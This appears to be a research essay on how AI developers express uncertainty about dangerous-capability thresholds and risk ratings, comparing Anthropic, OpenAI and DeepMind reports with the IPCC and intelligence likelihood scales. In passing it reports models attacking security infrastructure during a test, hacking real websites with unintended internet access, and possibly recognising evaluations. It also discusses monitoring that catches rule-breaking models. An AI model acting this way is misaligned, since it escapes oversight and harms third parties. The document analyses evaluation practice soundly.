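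For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used simple acceptance. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four current tests, so the company concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. The gap was large on three of them. The fourth tested whether the model could predict if altered virus shells will assemble, and Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. With a 5% chance of error, this score would pass under guarded acceptance only if the standard uncertainty were below 0.044. The test had 1,100 sequences, so sampling error is probably around 0.02, which leaves only a little room for an elicitation gap. Since a missed danger would do more harm at the Critical level than at High, one would expect a wider guard band for Critical.

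### Early-warning levels

Google DeepMind sets "early-warning alert thresholds" below its main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a model that had reached neither of two critical levels for cyberattacks but had crossed the alert threshold for one of them. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports the same result for a later model, with mitigations still active. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, it added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes one for stealth and situational awareness.

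An alert threshold can allow for measurement uncertainty, as a guard band does, but it can also allow for progress between tests. Suppose the hypothetical developer expects its model to improve by 0.05 before it can test again. It would then set the alert at about 0.53, allowing 0.12 for uncertainty and 0.05 for progress. If a company publishes only the alert level, readers can't tell how much of the margin is for each. They might think the company had allowed generously for error when most of the margin was for the next few months of training.

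### A score of 0.81 and an inconclusive result

Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks where any score above 0.80 counts as notable, but Anthropic gives no uncertainty for either score. If the standard uncertainty were 0.05, the chance that the true score exceeded 0.80 would be 58% for the first task and 92% for the second. A model that scored 0.79 would be almost indistinguishable from one that scored 0.81, but only the second would count as notable. To show with a 5% chance of error that a model's true score was below 0.80, Anthropic would need a measured score below about 0.72.

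The 0.81 result made little difference here because Anthropic had already treated weaker models as able to help with known weapons, so it did the same for Mythos 5.1. This is a reasonable use of prior information, which JCGM also allows. The missing uncertainty estimate would matter much more for the first model to approach 0.80.

The test of online influence campaigns came out differently. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at the highest difficulty and reported the median score out of 32:

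| Model, without safeguards | Discouraging voters | Deepening social divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1's score of 29.5 was in the range for Anthropic's higher manipulation threshold, but the company called the result inconclusive. Reporting an interval around the score wouldn't have made it conclusive, because the threshold partly concerns whether real people come to trust the model and keep the beliefs it gives them, which simulated campaigns can't establish, however many are run.

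A developer can honestly report a result as "inconclusive", and JCGM also mentions measuring again instead of accepting or rejecting. In the invented test, a developer that wanted a 5% limit on both mistakes would call any corrected score between 0.58 and 0.82 inconclusive, including its own 0.67. But it would still have to decide how to treat the model while it waited for a better test. For known biological weapons, Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to assume that the model had crossed the threshold. For manipulation, it wrote that the model had not "conclusively surpassed" the threshold, which is closer to guarded rejection, and said it was improving its safeguards while it built a new test. The difference might be justified if missing a dangerous manipulation capability would do less harm, but Anthropic doesn't make that argument in the card.

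### No evidence of danger and evidence of no danger

A developer that writes "we found no evidence that the model exceeds the threshold" may have tested the model thoroughly or hardly at all. The statement is informative only if the test had enough power, which is the chance of detecting a capability of a given size if it exists. Under guarded rejection, the invented developer would detect a true value of 0.80 only 38% of the time, so it would usually find no clear evidence of danger even though the model is well above the threshold.

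The developer has to meet the stricter standard of guarded acceptance to claim evidence that the model lacks the capability. This requires a precise test, because a model rarely passes an imprecise one unless its true value is well below the threshold. To have an 80% chance of passing, a model needs a true value of about 0.51 or less when the uncertainty is 0.075, but 0.61 is low enough when the uncertainty is 0.036.

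Anthropic's exercise on defending against a crop disease had too little statistical power to detect a difference between teams with and without specialists. Two teams included specialists and three did not, and Anthropic reports that graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. Two specialist teams can be placed among five in ten ways, so even if both had beaten all three generalist teams, the chance of that happening by luck would have been one in ten. No ranking could therefore have met the usual 5% standard. Anthropic concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise, which is at least the cautious reading because it makes the model look more capable.

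Evaluators can check a test's power by running it on a model that they know has the problem. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents had a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Sol's result shows that the test can catch this behavior, which makes Astra's zero stronger evidence than it would be alone. The test could still miss a model that recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI later revised the Astra card to warn that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

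### Uncertainty in the threshold

JCGM treats the limit as an exact number. That works for the invented developer, which chose 0.70 as its threshold. The developer may be unsure whether danger begins there, but the threshold has no measurement error. When a developer bases a threshold on human performance, it has to estimate the threshold from a sample of people, which introduces measurement error.

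OpenAI and Anthropic derive different thresholds from the same 36 virologists' results on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic uses the experts' average, 22.1%. OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of the score that would beat 80% of experts. A model scoring 27% would therefore exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The choice of threshold no longer matters for today's models, which score well over 50%.

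Other baselines rest on fewer people:

| OpenAI test | Basis of the threshold | Threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41–45% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48–63% |
| SHP2 protein function | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.60 | 0.40 |

An 80th percentile estimated from 12 scientists is very uncertain. Even if OpenAI had drawn them at random from everyone with similar training, there would be a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all 12 were below the true 80th percentile. The bar also depends on who takes part and how long they get. In Anthropic's RNA design test, the 57 participants had two to three hours each, and the bar would presumably have been higher with a week.

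When the threshold is an estimate, the developer can combine its uncertainty with that of the score, provided the two errors are unrelated. Suppose the invented threshold of 0.70 had been the average score of 12 experts, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between experts. The threshold would have a standard uncertainty of 0.029, and the combined standard uncertainty would rise from 0.075 to 0.080. The developer would then need a corrected score under 0.57 instead of 0.58. The effect is small here because the score is much more uncertain than the threshold.

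A survey of opinions is harder to treat this way. OpenAI writes that setting a threshold "is difficult" for each of its three newest biology tests, and it expects to revise them. Averaging 14 opinions hides how much the experts disagreed. It would be more useful to publish how many of them would have set the threshold for the protein test at or below Astra's 0.40.

No standard deviation is available for thresholds defined in words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines critical levels as those at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Two people could agree on everything Astra did to one browser and one operating system and still disagree about whether this amounts to "many" critical systems. More testing helps only if the answer becomes the same under every reasonable reading of the definition. Otherwise, a developer could have several people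 apply the definition separately to the same evidence, then report how many reached each conclusion.

### Does precaution make thresholds meaningless?

Critics can object that labels become uninformative if developers treat every threshold they cannot rule out as crossed. Tests have become too easy for the best models, so ruling out a threshold gets harder each year. OpenAI's "High" for GPT-5.6 covers both its flagship model, Sol, and its fastest and cheapest, Luna. A reader can't tell from the label alone whether Luna is nearly as dangerous as Sol or whether OpenAI just couldn't exclude the possibility. False alarms also hinder users. Anthropic admits that its cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 block some harmless work because it chose a wide safety margin.

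Precaution may also weaken developers' incentive to measure capabilities. Anthropic writes that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. This saves effort, but it leaves outsiders with a poorer record of how capabilities are changing.

The objection is right about the labels, but it doesn't justify dropping the precautions. A developer can report its estimate separately from its decision. The invented developer could write that its model has about a 35% chance of being above 0.70 and that it will apply the stronger safeguards anyway. Readers would learn more from this than from "above" or "below". Precaution can also be temporary, as it was for Astra, although the extra tests there confirmed the danger. But a developer whose safeguards are already running has less reason to pay for tests that might let it remove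 them.

Developers can also avoid basing every safeguard on one yes-or-no decision. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its higher biological threshold, but it still restricted the model's help with some advanced biology more tightly than it had for weaker models. A false alarm does more harm with some safeguards than with others, so each safeguard can have its own guard band. The invented developer might monitor use more closely once the chance of exceeding 0.70 passes 5%, limit access to vetted users at 20%, and withhold the model at 50%. At 35%, it would take the first two steps.

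## Putting likelihood and confidence into words

The hypothetical developer has calculated a 35% chance that its model is above the threshold of 0.70. To put this in a summary, the developer needs a likelihood term for the 35% and a rating of the evidence behind it. Climate scientists and US intelligence analysts have official vocabularies for this, and the two groups would describe the result differently.

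### The two official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, set out its current terms for likelihood and confidence in a 2010 guidance note for its authors. US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose 2015 version lists seven likelihood terms, each with a synonym.

| IPCC term | Range | ICD 203 term | Range |
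|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
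| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

IPCC authors can also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%.

The IPCC's ranges overlap. "Unlikely" includes even very small probabilities, so an event with a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The ICD 203 ranges meet only at their edges, so "unlikely" there means a chance of at least 20%. But the ICD 203 scale runs only from 1% to 99%, so it has no term for a one-in-a-thousand chance.

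Both systems rate confidence in the evidence separately from likelihood. IPCC authors consider how robust the evidence is and how much scientists agree, then choose one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". The guidance note states that these levels should not be read as probabilities. Intelligence analysts consider the logic of the judgment, the quantity and quality of their sources, and how well they understand the topic.

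The systems differ on how to combine the two ratings. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. IPCC authors often do put both in one sentence. For example, *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) quotes an IPCC statement that warming above 6°C would be "very unlikely" if carbon dioxide doubled, with "medium confidence".

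That statement also departs from the IPCC's own guidance, which generally reserves likelihood terms for findings with high or very high confidence. When the evidence is weaker, authors should give only a confidence level, or just describe the evidence and the level of agreement.

The invented developer has weak evidence. It has one test of 100 tasks and a panel's estimate of the elicitation gap, and no outside evaluator has repeated the work. An author who applied the IPCC guidance strictly would therefore rate confidence as low and leave out the likelihood term. That suits a scientific assessment that can wait for more research, but the developer has to choose its safeguards now and needs a probability to do so. The ICD 203 approach seems better here, because analysts can give a likelihood and then warn in a second sentence that its basis is poor.

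### One result, several words

The word for the developer's result depends on the scale and on which errors the developer counts:

| Errors included | Chance of being above 0.70 | IPCC term | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 5% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Sampling, prompt and grader | 13% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| The same, plus a gap between 0 and 0.05 | 22% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
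| The same, plus a gap between 0 and 0.10 | 35% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| The same, plus a gap between 0 and 0.20 | 59% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| The same, plus a gap between 0 and 0.30 | 74% | Likely | Likely |

The developer's estimate of 35% is just inside the IPCC's middle range. When the developer instead assumed a small chance of one very effective technique, it estimated 30%, which is "unlikely" on the IPCC scale. A small change in the model of the elicitation gap can therefore change which likelihood term applies, even though the same safeguards are needed at 30% and 35%.

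The developer could also report the 65% chance that the model is below the threshold. ICD 203 calls that "likely", so an accurate summary could read "The model is likely below the threshold." Many readers would think this clears the model, but a developer with a 5% limit on missed dangers could not clear it.

### How the climate scale has worked

IPCC authors have had official uncertainty terms for decades, but they don't all use them the same way. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, describe earlier interviews in which some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others regarded confidence as a judgment about how good the likelihood estimate was.

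In 2018, Kause and colleagues surveyed authors working on the IPCC's sixth round of assessments. Of the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 50% of the engineers and 53% of the social scientists. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, evaluation reports also draw on several professions, and a developer can't assume that its biologists and security specialists will apply a shared scale in the same way.

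The authors mostly assigned higher confidence when the evidence was more robust and agreement was greater, as the guidance intends, but they gave more weight to evidence than to agreement. They were less comfortable when the two conflicted. When evidence was robust but agreement was low, 14% declined to assign any confidence level, compared with 3% when both were high. AI evaluators may often face this combination, for example when a model scores very well on tests but experts disagree about whether it would help an attacker.

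The survey also tested whether the authors treated the likelihood and confidence scales as separate. Each author saw "likely" and "very unlikely" paired with "high confidence" or "medium confidence", and wrote down the range of probabilities each phrase represented. Officially, the confidence level should not affect the range. But the authors gave wider ranges for "medium confidence" than for "high confidence", and wider ranges still when they read the phrases in real IPCC sentences. Their ranges only partly matched the official ones.

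It is reasonable to be less sure of a probability when the evidence is weak, but an author may already have chosen a milder likelihood term for that reason. A reader who then widens the term's probability range counts the same doubt twice.

### What the probabilities mean

Dethier argues that the IPCC's likelihood terms have no single meaning, because the studies behind them use different kinds of statistics. In studies of how much warming people have caused, "very likely" can mean that a classical test rejected the opposite hypothesis at the 10% level. The 10% describes how often such a test would reject a hypothesis that is true. The likelihoods for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide come from Bayesian calculations, which give the probability that the warming falls within a given range.

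The IPCC sometimes merges likelihood and confidence. To estimate how much people had warmed the climate by 2010–2019, it took a Bayesian range of 0.89–1.17°C, a classical range of 0.92–1.30°C and a third study's range of 0.94–1.22°C. It chose the smallest range in tenths of a degree that contained all three, 0.8–1.3°C, and called it "likely".

Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a claim fits the evidence according to the best available method, rather than a long-run frequency or the authors' degree of belief. Under this reading, the IPCC can compare studies that use different methods, but it is harder to decide how to act on a result.

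An evaluation report could easily mix meanings too. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, a developer might call a success rate above 14% "very unlikely" because of a statistical bound. It might also call hidden goals "very unlikely" because its staff believe the model has none. A few words on where each probability came from, such as "from the test results" or "in our experts' judgment", would prevent this confusion.

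A weaker likelihood term can allow for errors that a calculation leaves out, as the IPCC's treatment of the three studies shows. Each study gave a 90% range, but the IPCC used "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. The difference leaves room for errors that the studies share. The invented developer could also choose a weaker term, because its uncertainty budget covers only four sources of error, as long as it states that it has done so. Otherwise readers couldn't tell how much the term already allows for errors outside the budget.

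### A proposal for AI safety

In 2024, an AI safety researcher proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially in writing for the public. The researcher compared AI safety with climate science, where real scientific disagreement mixes with bad-faith opposition and honest confusion, and thought clearer terms would mainly help people who were honestly confused. The IPCC's terms were a natural choice because they had remained in use through thirty years of controversy.

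The main objection, which the researcher raised in the proposal, is that AI safety often deals with more extreme probabilities. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything below 1%, but a 0.9% chance of a catastrophe is very different from a 0.001% chance. The researcher proposed using numbers at the extremes. A review posted with the proposal suggested putting a number or range in brackets after every term, as in "likely (75%)", so that writers wouldn't need a table of definitions. This would also solve the invented developer's problem, since "unlikely (35%)" and "about as likely as not (35%)" give readers the same probability.

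The proposal covers only likelihood and leaves out the IPCC's confidence scale. Anthropic's risk reports show why a developer needs both.

### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR both agreed with the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

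In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating, "Very low but not negligible". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) left out the "very" and reported that the company considered the risk "low, but not negligible".

Anthropic was no more careful with the difference between "low" and "very low". In the summary table of its Risk Report that month, it rated the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low", with "substantial uncertainty". In the sentence below the table, it called all four risks "low". That is consistent with the table only if "low" includes "very low", as the IPCC's "unlikely" includes "very unlikely".

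Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated Claude Mythos Preview's risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating stayed at "very low" although the risk had risen. If "very low" meant anything below 1%, the risk could grow from 0.01% to 0.9% without changing the rating. Anthropic also had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the harmful actions the company had considered. This could mean that Anthropic put the probability at perhaps 70%, or that it was nearly sure but had only moderately good evidence.

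Later that month, METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

That evidence was mainly a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have picked the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%.

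METR found other problems with the survey. Employees could see from its title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. Five employees first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model had reached that level, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

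METR accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. So METR and Anthropic agreed about the likelihood but disagreed about how well the report supported it. METR could have said this in two short sentences using separate terms for likelihood and confidence in the evidence, but because there was only one rating, it needed a long review to explain its position.

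On 9 June, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that gave the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Until then, anyone who read only the summary got the wrong rating. A number beside each word would have made the mistake easier to catch.

Seven weeks after the correction, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August Risk Report. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's claims about misalignment supported "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. Lower confidence in the evidence therefore raised the likelihood rating.

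A company can legitimately raise its risk estimate when it becomes less sure of its safety argument, even if the model has not changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it is not. A company that is 98% sure of its argument should put the overall risk at about 0.2%. If its certainty falls to 90%, the estimate rises to about 0.6%. When an estimate is already close to zero, extra doubt can raise it much more than it can lower it.

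Mowshowitz agreed that "low" was the right rating, partly because he thought Anthropic might be wrong about much more than it allowed for. He also noticed that Anthropic had rated one component, the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low". The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one component, so the overall rating couldn't be "very low".

### How the press reported the change

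Most readers learned about the new rating from headlines. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributed it to recent cybersecurity incidents. A story on Webull, an investment site, explained more fully that the change came partly from greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Both explanations can be true, since the incidents gave Anthropic reasons to doubt its argument. But "risks rising" suggests that the models had become more dangerous, rather than that Anthropic was more uncertain and knew less than it had thought.

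The story changed further in OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary. According to the summary, Anthropic was withholding an internal model called Model 2 because of these increased concerns, but Anthropic had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release.

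The rating for automated research caused a different confusion. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as staying at "low", though with less conviction than before. In February, Anthropic had rated it "very low" in a table but "low" in the sentence below, so whether the rating changed depends on which of the two is used for comparison.

Journalists will shorten findings whatever vocabulary a report uses. Anthropic could still have made the change harder to misread by publishing the likelihood and the confidence in the evidence separately, and saying which one had changed.

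### No numbers behind the words

Anthropic doesn't attach a probability to any of the ratings in these summaries. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires an overall risk assessment in every Risk Report but doesn't set a scale for it. The February report does give a number for a related idea, counting a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as "very large". But nobody can turn that into a probability without knowing how likely the catastrophe was to begin with.

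METR came closest to defining "very low" when it suggested adding the answer "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" to Anthropic's staff survey. The survey's lowest answer had allowed a chance of up to 50%.

The lack of numbers matters more in the August report because Anthropic divided the risk of misalignment into factors meant to be multiplied. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) defines the risk from each type of misalignment as the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic describes these factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", which cannot be multiplied.

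Anthropic considers severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe, but the risk this implies depends on how the terms are defined. If "somewhat likely" means the same as "likely", the chance that such misalignment occurs and the safeguards fail would be between 1% and 9% with the ICD 203 ranges, and between 0% and 3.4% with the IPCC ranges. These aren't Anthropic's estimates, and the company may have had far smaller probabilities in mind. But its wording is consistent with a 9% chance of catastrophe, which most people would not describe as low.

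### Should catastrophic risks have numbers?

Stating a probability as a number lets people weigh it against the size of the possible harm. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a 1% chance of it means 10,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means one expected death. A report could describe either chance as "very low". A developer that has set its highest acceptable chance at 0.1% couldn't tell from that description whether the risk was within its limit.

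Numbers would also expose disagreements. Anthropic and METR both wrote "very low", but one may have meant 1% and the other 0.01%.

On the other hand, there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so any number would come from judgment, and people may be poor judges of this. Based on its randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR doubts that employees can give calibrated answers about AI's effect even on their own work. Distinguishing a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.01% chance would be harder still for them.

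Under the IPCC's guidance, authors shouldn't assign even a confidence level when scientists poorly understand the processes behind an outcome. They should describe the evidence and agreement, and explain what the outcome depends on. Much of the risk from misaligned AI is probably this poorly understood.

A company also has reasons to distort a published figure. It would know that "Anthropic sees 1% chance of catastrophe" makes a worse headline than "Anthropic sees low risk", and might choose 0.1% because it sounds acceptable. A probability is also meaningless until the company defines the event and the time period. An event such as "contributing significantly to later catastrophic outcomes" would be difficult to recognize even after it happened.

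These are good arguments against a precise figure, but a company could publish a broad range instead. It could define "very low" as below 0.1% for harm that begins within the next six months, and "low" as between 0.1% and 1%. Each range covers a factor of ten or more, so the company doesn't need a precise estimate to choose between them. If it can't defend even a range that broad, it doesn't know that the risk is very low. It should instead write that it has found no sign of the danger, and describe how hard it looked.

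A company under pressure can distort an estimate in words as easily as in numbers, and "very low" is harder to prove wrong than "0.1%".

### Calibrating a vocabulary

Evaluators may misuse "unlikely" even when it is defined as 20–45%. Their use of the word is calibrated if the events they call "unlikely" happen 20–45% of the time. To check this, they have to record their forecasts in advance, with a date and a clear rule for deciding what happened, and later compare them with the outcomes.

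One method is to collect every forecast that used a given term and count how many came true. This takes many forecasts. If 7 of 20 "unlikely" events happened, the observed rate would be 35%, in the middle of the range for that term. But the 95% interval would run from 18% to 57%, so the evaluators might be describing even chances as unlikely.

A second method scores each forecast and averages the results. The Brier score is:

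Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The hypothetical developer could use its result to forecast whether, a year from now, an outside team with ten times the computing budget will score above 0.70 on 400 new tasks of the same kind. If the developer put the chance at 35%, its forecast would score 0.42 if this happened and 0.12 if it did not, where lower is better. If it counted only sampling error and put the chance at 5%, its forecast would score 0.90 if this happened and almost 0 if it did not. When the true chance is 35%, the expected score is 0.23 for the 35% forecast and 0.32 for the 5% forecast, so the developer gains nothing on average by understating the risk.

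An evaluator can be perfectly calibrated and still be of no use for telling models apart. If a third of all new models cross some threshold, an evaluator who gives every model a 33% chance of crossing it will be in this position. The Brier score rewards evaluators who are calibrated and also willing to give different probabilities for different models.

### Which claims evaluators can score

Claims about later measurements are the easiest to score. In June, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 at 161.29 on its capability index, with a 95% interval from 157.32 to 165.39, and judged that the model was on the established trend. If it had also published a range for its next model, anyone could later have checked it against the new model's score. The forecast would need careful wording, because Anthropic recalculates the index for all models whenever it adds new ones.

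Corrections to old tests can serve the same purpose. The June card reports that earlier runs of one test, in which the model tries to make a small language model train faster, had used different types of processor. Anthropic therefore retested eight older models on one type of processor. The new scores ranged from 0.5% lower to 59% higher than the originals. If Anthropic had published each original score with a 95% range of plus or minus 20%, only four of the eight new scores would have fallen within it.

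Some other claims could also be scored if evaluators defined them more precisely:

| Claim | Can evaluators score it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| The model could not replace an entry-level researcher within three months | Yes, with an agreed definition of the job | Give it the job's tasks after three months |
| The model is "likely unable" to automate research projects lasting several weeks | Yes, with an agreed set of projects | Run the projects later with better tools |
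| Monitoring would probably catch a model that broke the rules | Partly | Stage violations and count how many the monitors catch |
| The model has no hidden dangerous goals | Rarely | Later research could prove it wrong but hardly prove it right |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | No | Too few forecasts, and one failure would be a disaster |

For the last claim, suppose "very low" means below 1%. Evaluators would need about 300 independent forecasts without a catastrophe to confirm that rate with 95% confidence. Anthropic rates about four threats two to four times a year, so collecting 300 forecasts would take roughly 20 to 40 years. Even then, the forecasts wouldn't be independent, because each report reuses much of the previous report's argument.

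A company can still build a track record on the claims that support its rating. Anthropic's argument in August relied partly on its ability to notice misbehavior. Mowshowitz objected that the company had failed to notice that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. It found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. This is one failure, and the company may have improved its monitoring since, but it should lower readers' confidence the next time the company gives a rating of "very low".

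A company that is well calibrated on ordinary forecasts may still be wrong about catastrophes. Predicting next quarter's test scores takes a different skill from judging the chance of something that has never happened, and a forecaster whose 30% estimates are reliable can be badly wrong at 0.1%. Poor calibration is more informative, because if events a company calls "very unlikely" keep happening in its own tests, readers shouldn't trust it when it says a disaster is very unlikely.

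## How decision-makers read statements of uncertainty

The hypothetical developer estimates a 35% chance that its model is above the threshold, which it could call "unlikely" under ICD 203. The word conveys that estimate only if the executive or regulator reading it thinks of a number near 35%. For decades, researchers have tested how people interpret such terms, mostly using statements about climate change and foreign affairs.

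### What people take "unlikely" to mean

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he told a senior State Department official he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

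Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, from around the same time as Kent's essay, reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. Wark counted a term as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers were within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Probably" and "unlikely" passed in both groups, while "serious possibility" failed in both. "Might", "could" and "suggests" failed too. "May" passed among the analysts, who most often took it to mean 50%. These analysts would presumably have read Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" a threshold as an even chance.

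People can agree on what a probability word means and still differ from the official scale. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked members of the public, about half of them Australian, what the ICD 203 terms meant.

| Who gave the figure | "Unlikely" means |
|---|---|
| Kent, advising readers of intelligence estimates | About 25% |
| Wark's analysts and policy officials (most common answer) | 20% |
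| The public, with no context (average) | 22% |
| The public, reading sentences from US intelligence reports (average) | 29% |
| Readers of climate statements (average) | 44% |
| ICD 203 | 20–45% |

If a developer used "unlikely" to mean a 35% chance and a regulator took it to mean 20%, the regulator would underestimate the developer's figure by almost half, even though the developer had used the term correctly.

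### The range beside the word

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes the largest test of the climate scale, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that the authors had in mind. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. The other saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The last two columns show how many estimates fell within the official range:

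| Term | Official range | Separate table | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 19% | 37% |

The average rose from 27% to 40%. Most errors were towards 50%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

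Most people gave a wrong answer even though the right one was in front of them. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of SciDev.Net that some participants may have let their own views of the climate affect their estimates. The way the IPCC writes its ranges may also have confused them. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people came closer to the intended meaning of "0–33%" than of "<33%".

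Readers may disagree about what a term means without objecting to it. Kent's board members hadn't objected to "serious possibility", and he discovered that they disagreed about its meaning only by asking them for numbers. The same may also be true of the IPCC's terms. An IPCC author interviewed by Verma and colleagues saw no need to change them, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and none had seriously objected.

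Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the ICD 203 scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They randomly assigned 924 people to one of four formats and asked for a best estimate and a range for each term. They measured agreement by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the full span of the two. Someone who took "unlikely" to mean 10–30% would score 29%, because that range and the official 20–45% share 10 points out of a span of 35.

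| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the reader hovers over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with a link to the table opened it, and those who did consulted it for about two of the eight sentences. Readers of an evaluation report probably wouldn't use a glossary at the back much more often.

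A later experiment also tested numerical ranges without words. In it, 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States read a forecast about displaced civilians that used NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Among people whose forecast contained only a word, the median estimate was close to 50% for both terms, although about half of them had seen the ranges beforehand. Many seem to have chosen 50% to mean "don't know". People whose forecast included the range distinguished "unlikely" from "likely" forecasts much better, and adding the word to the range made no measurable difference.

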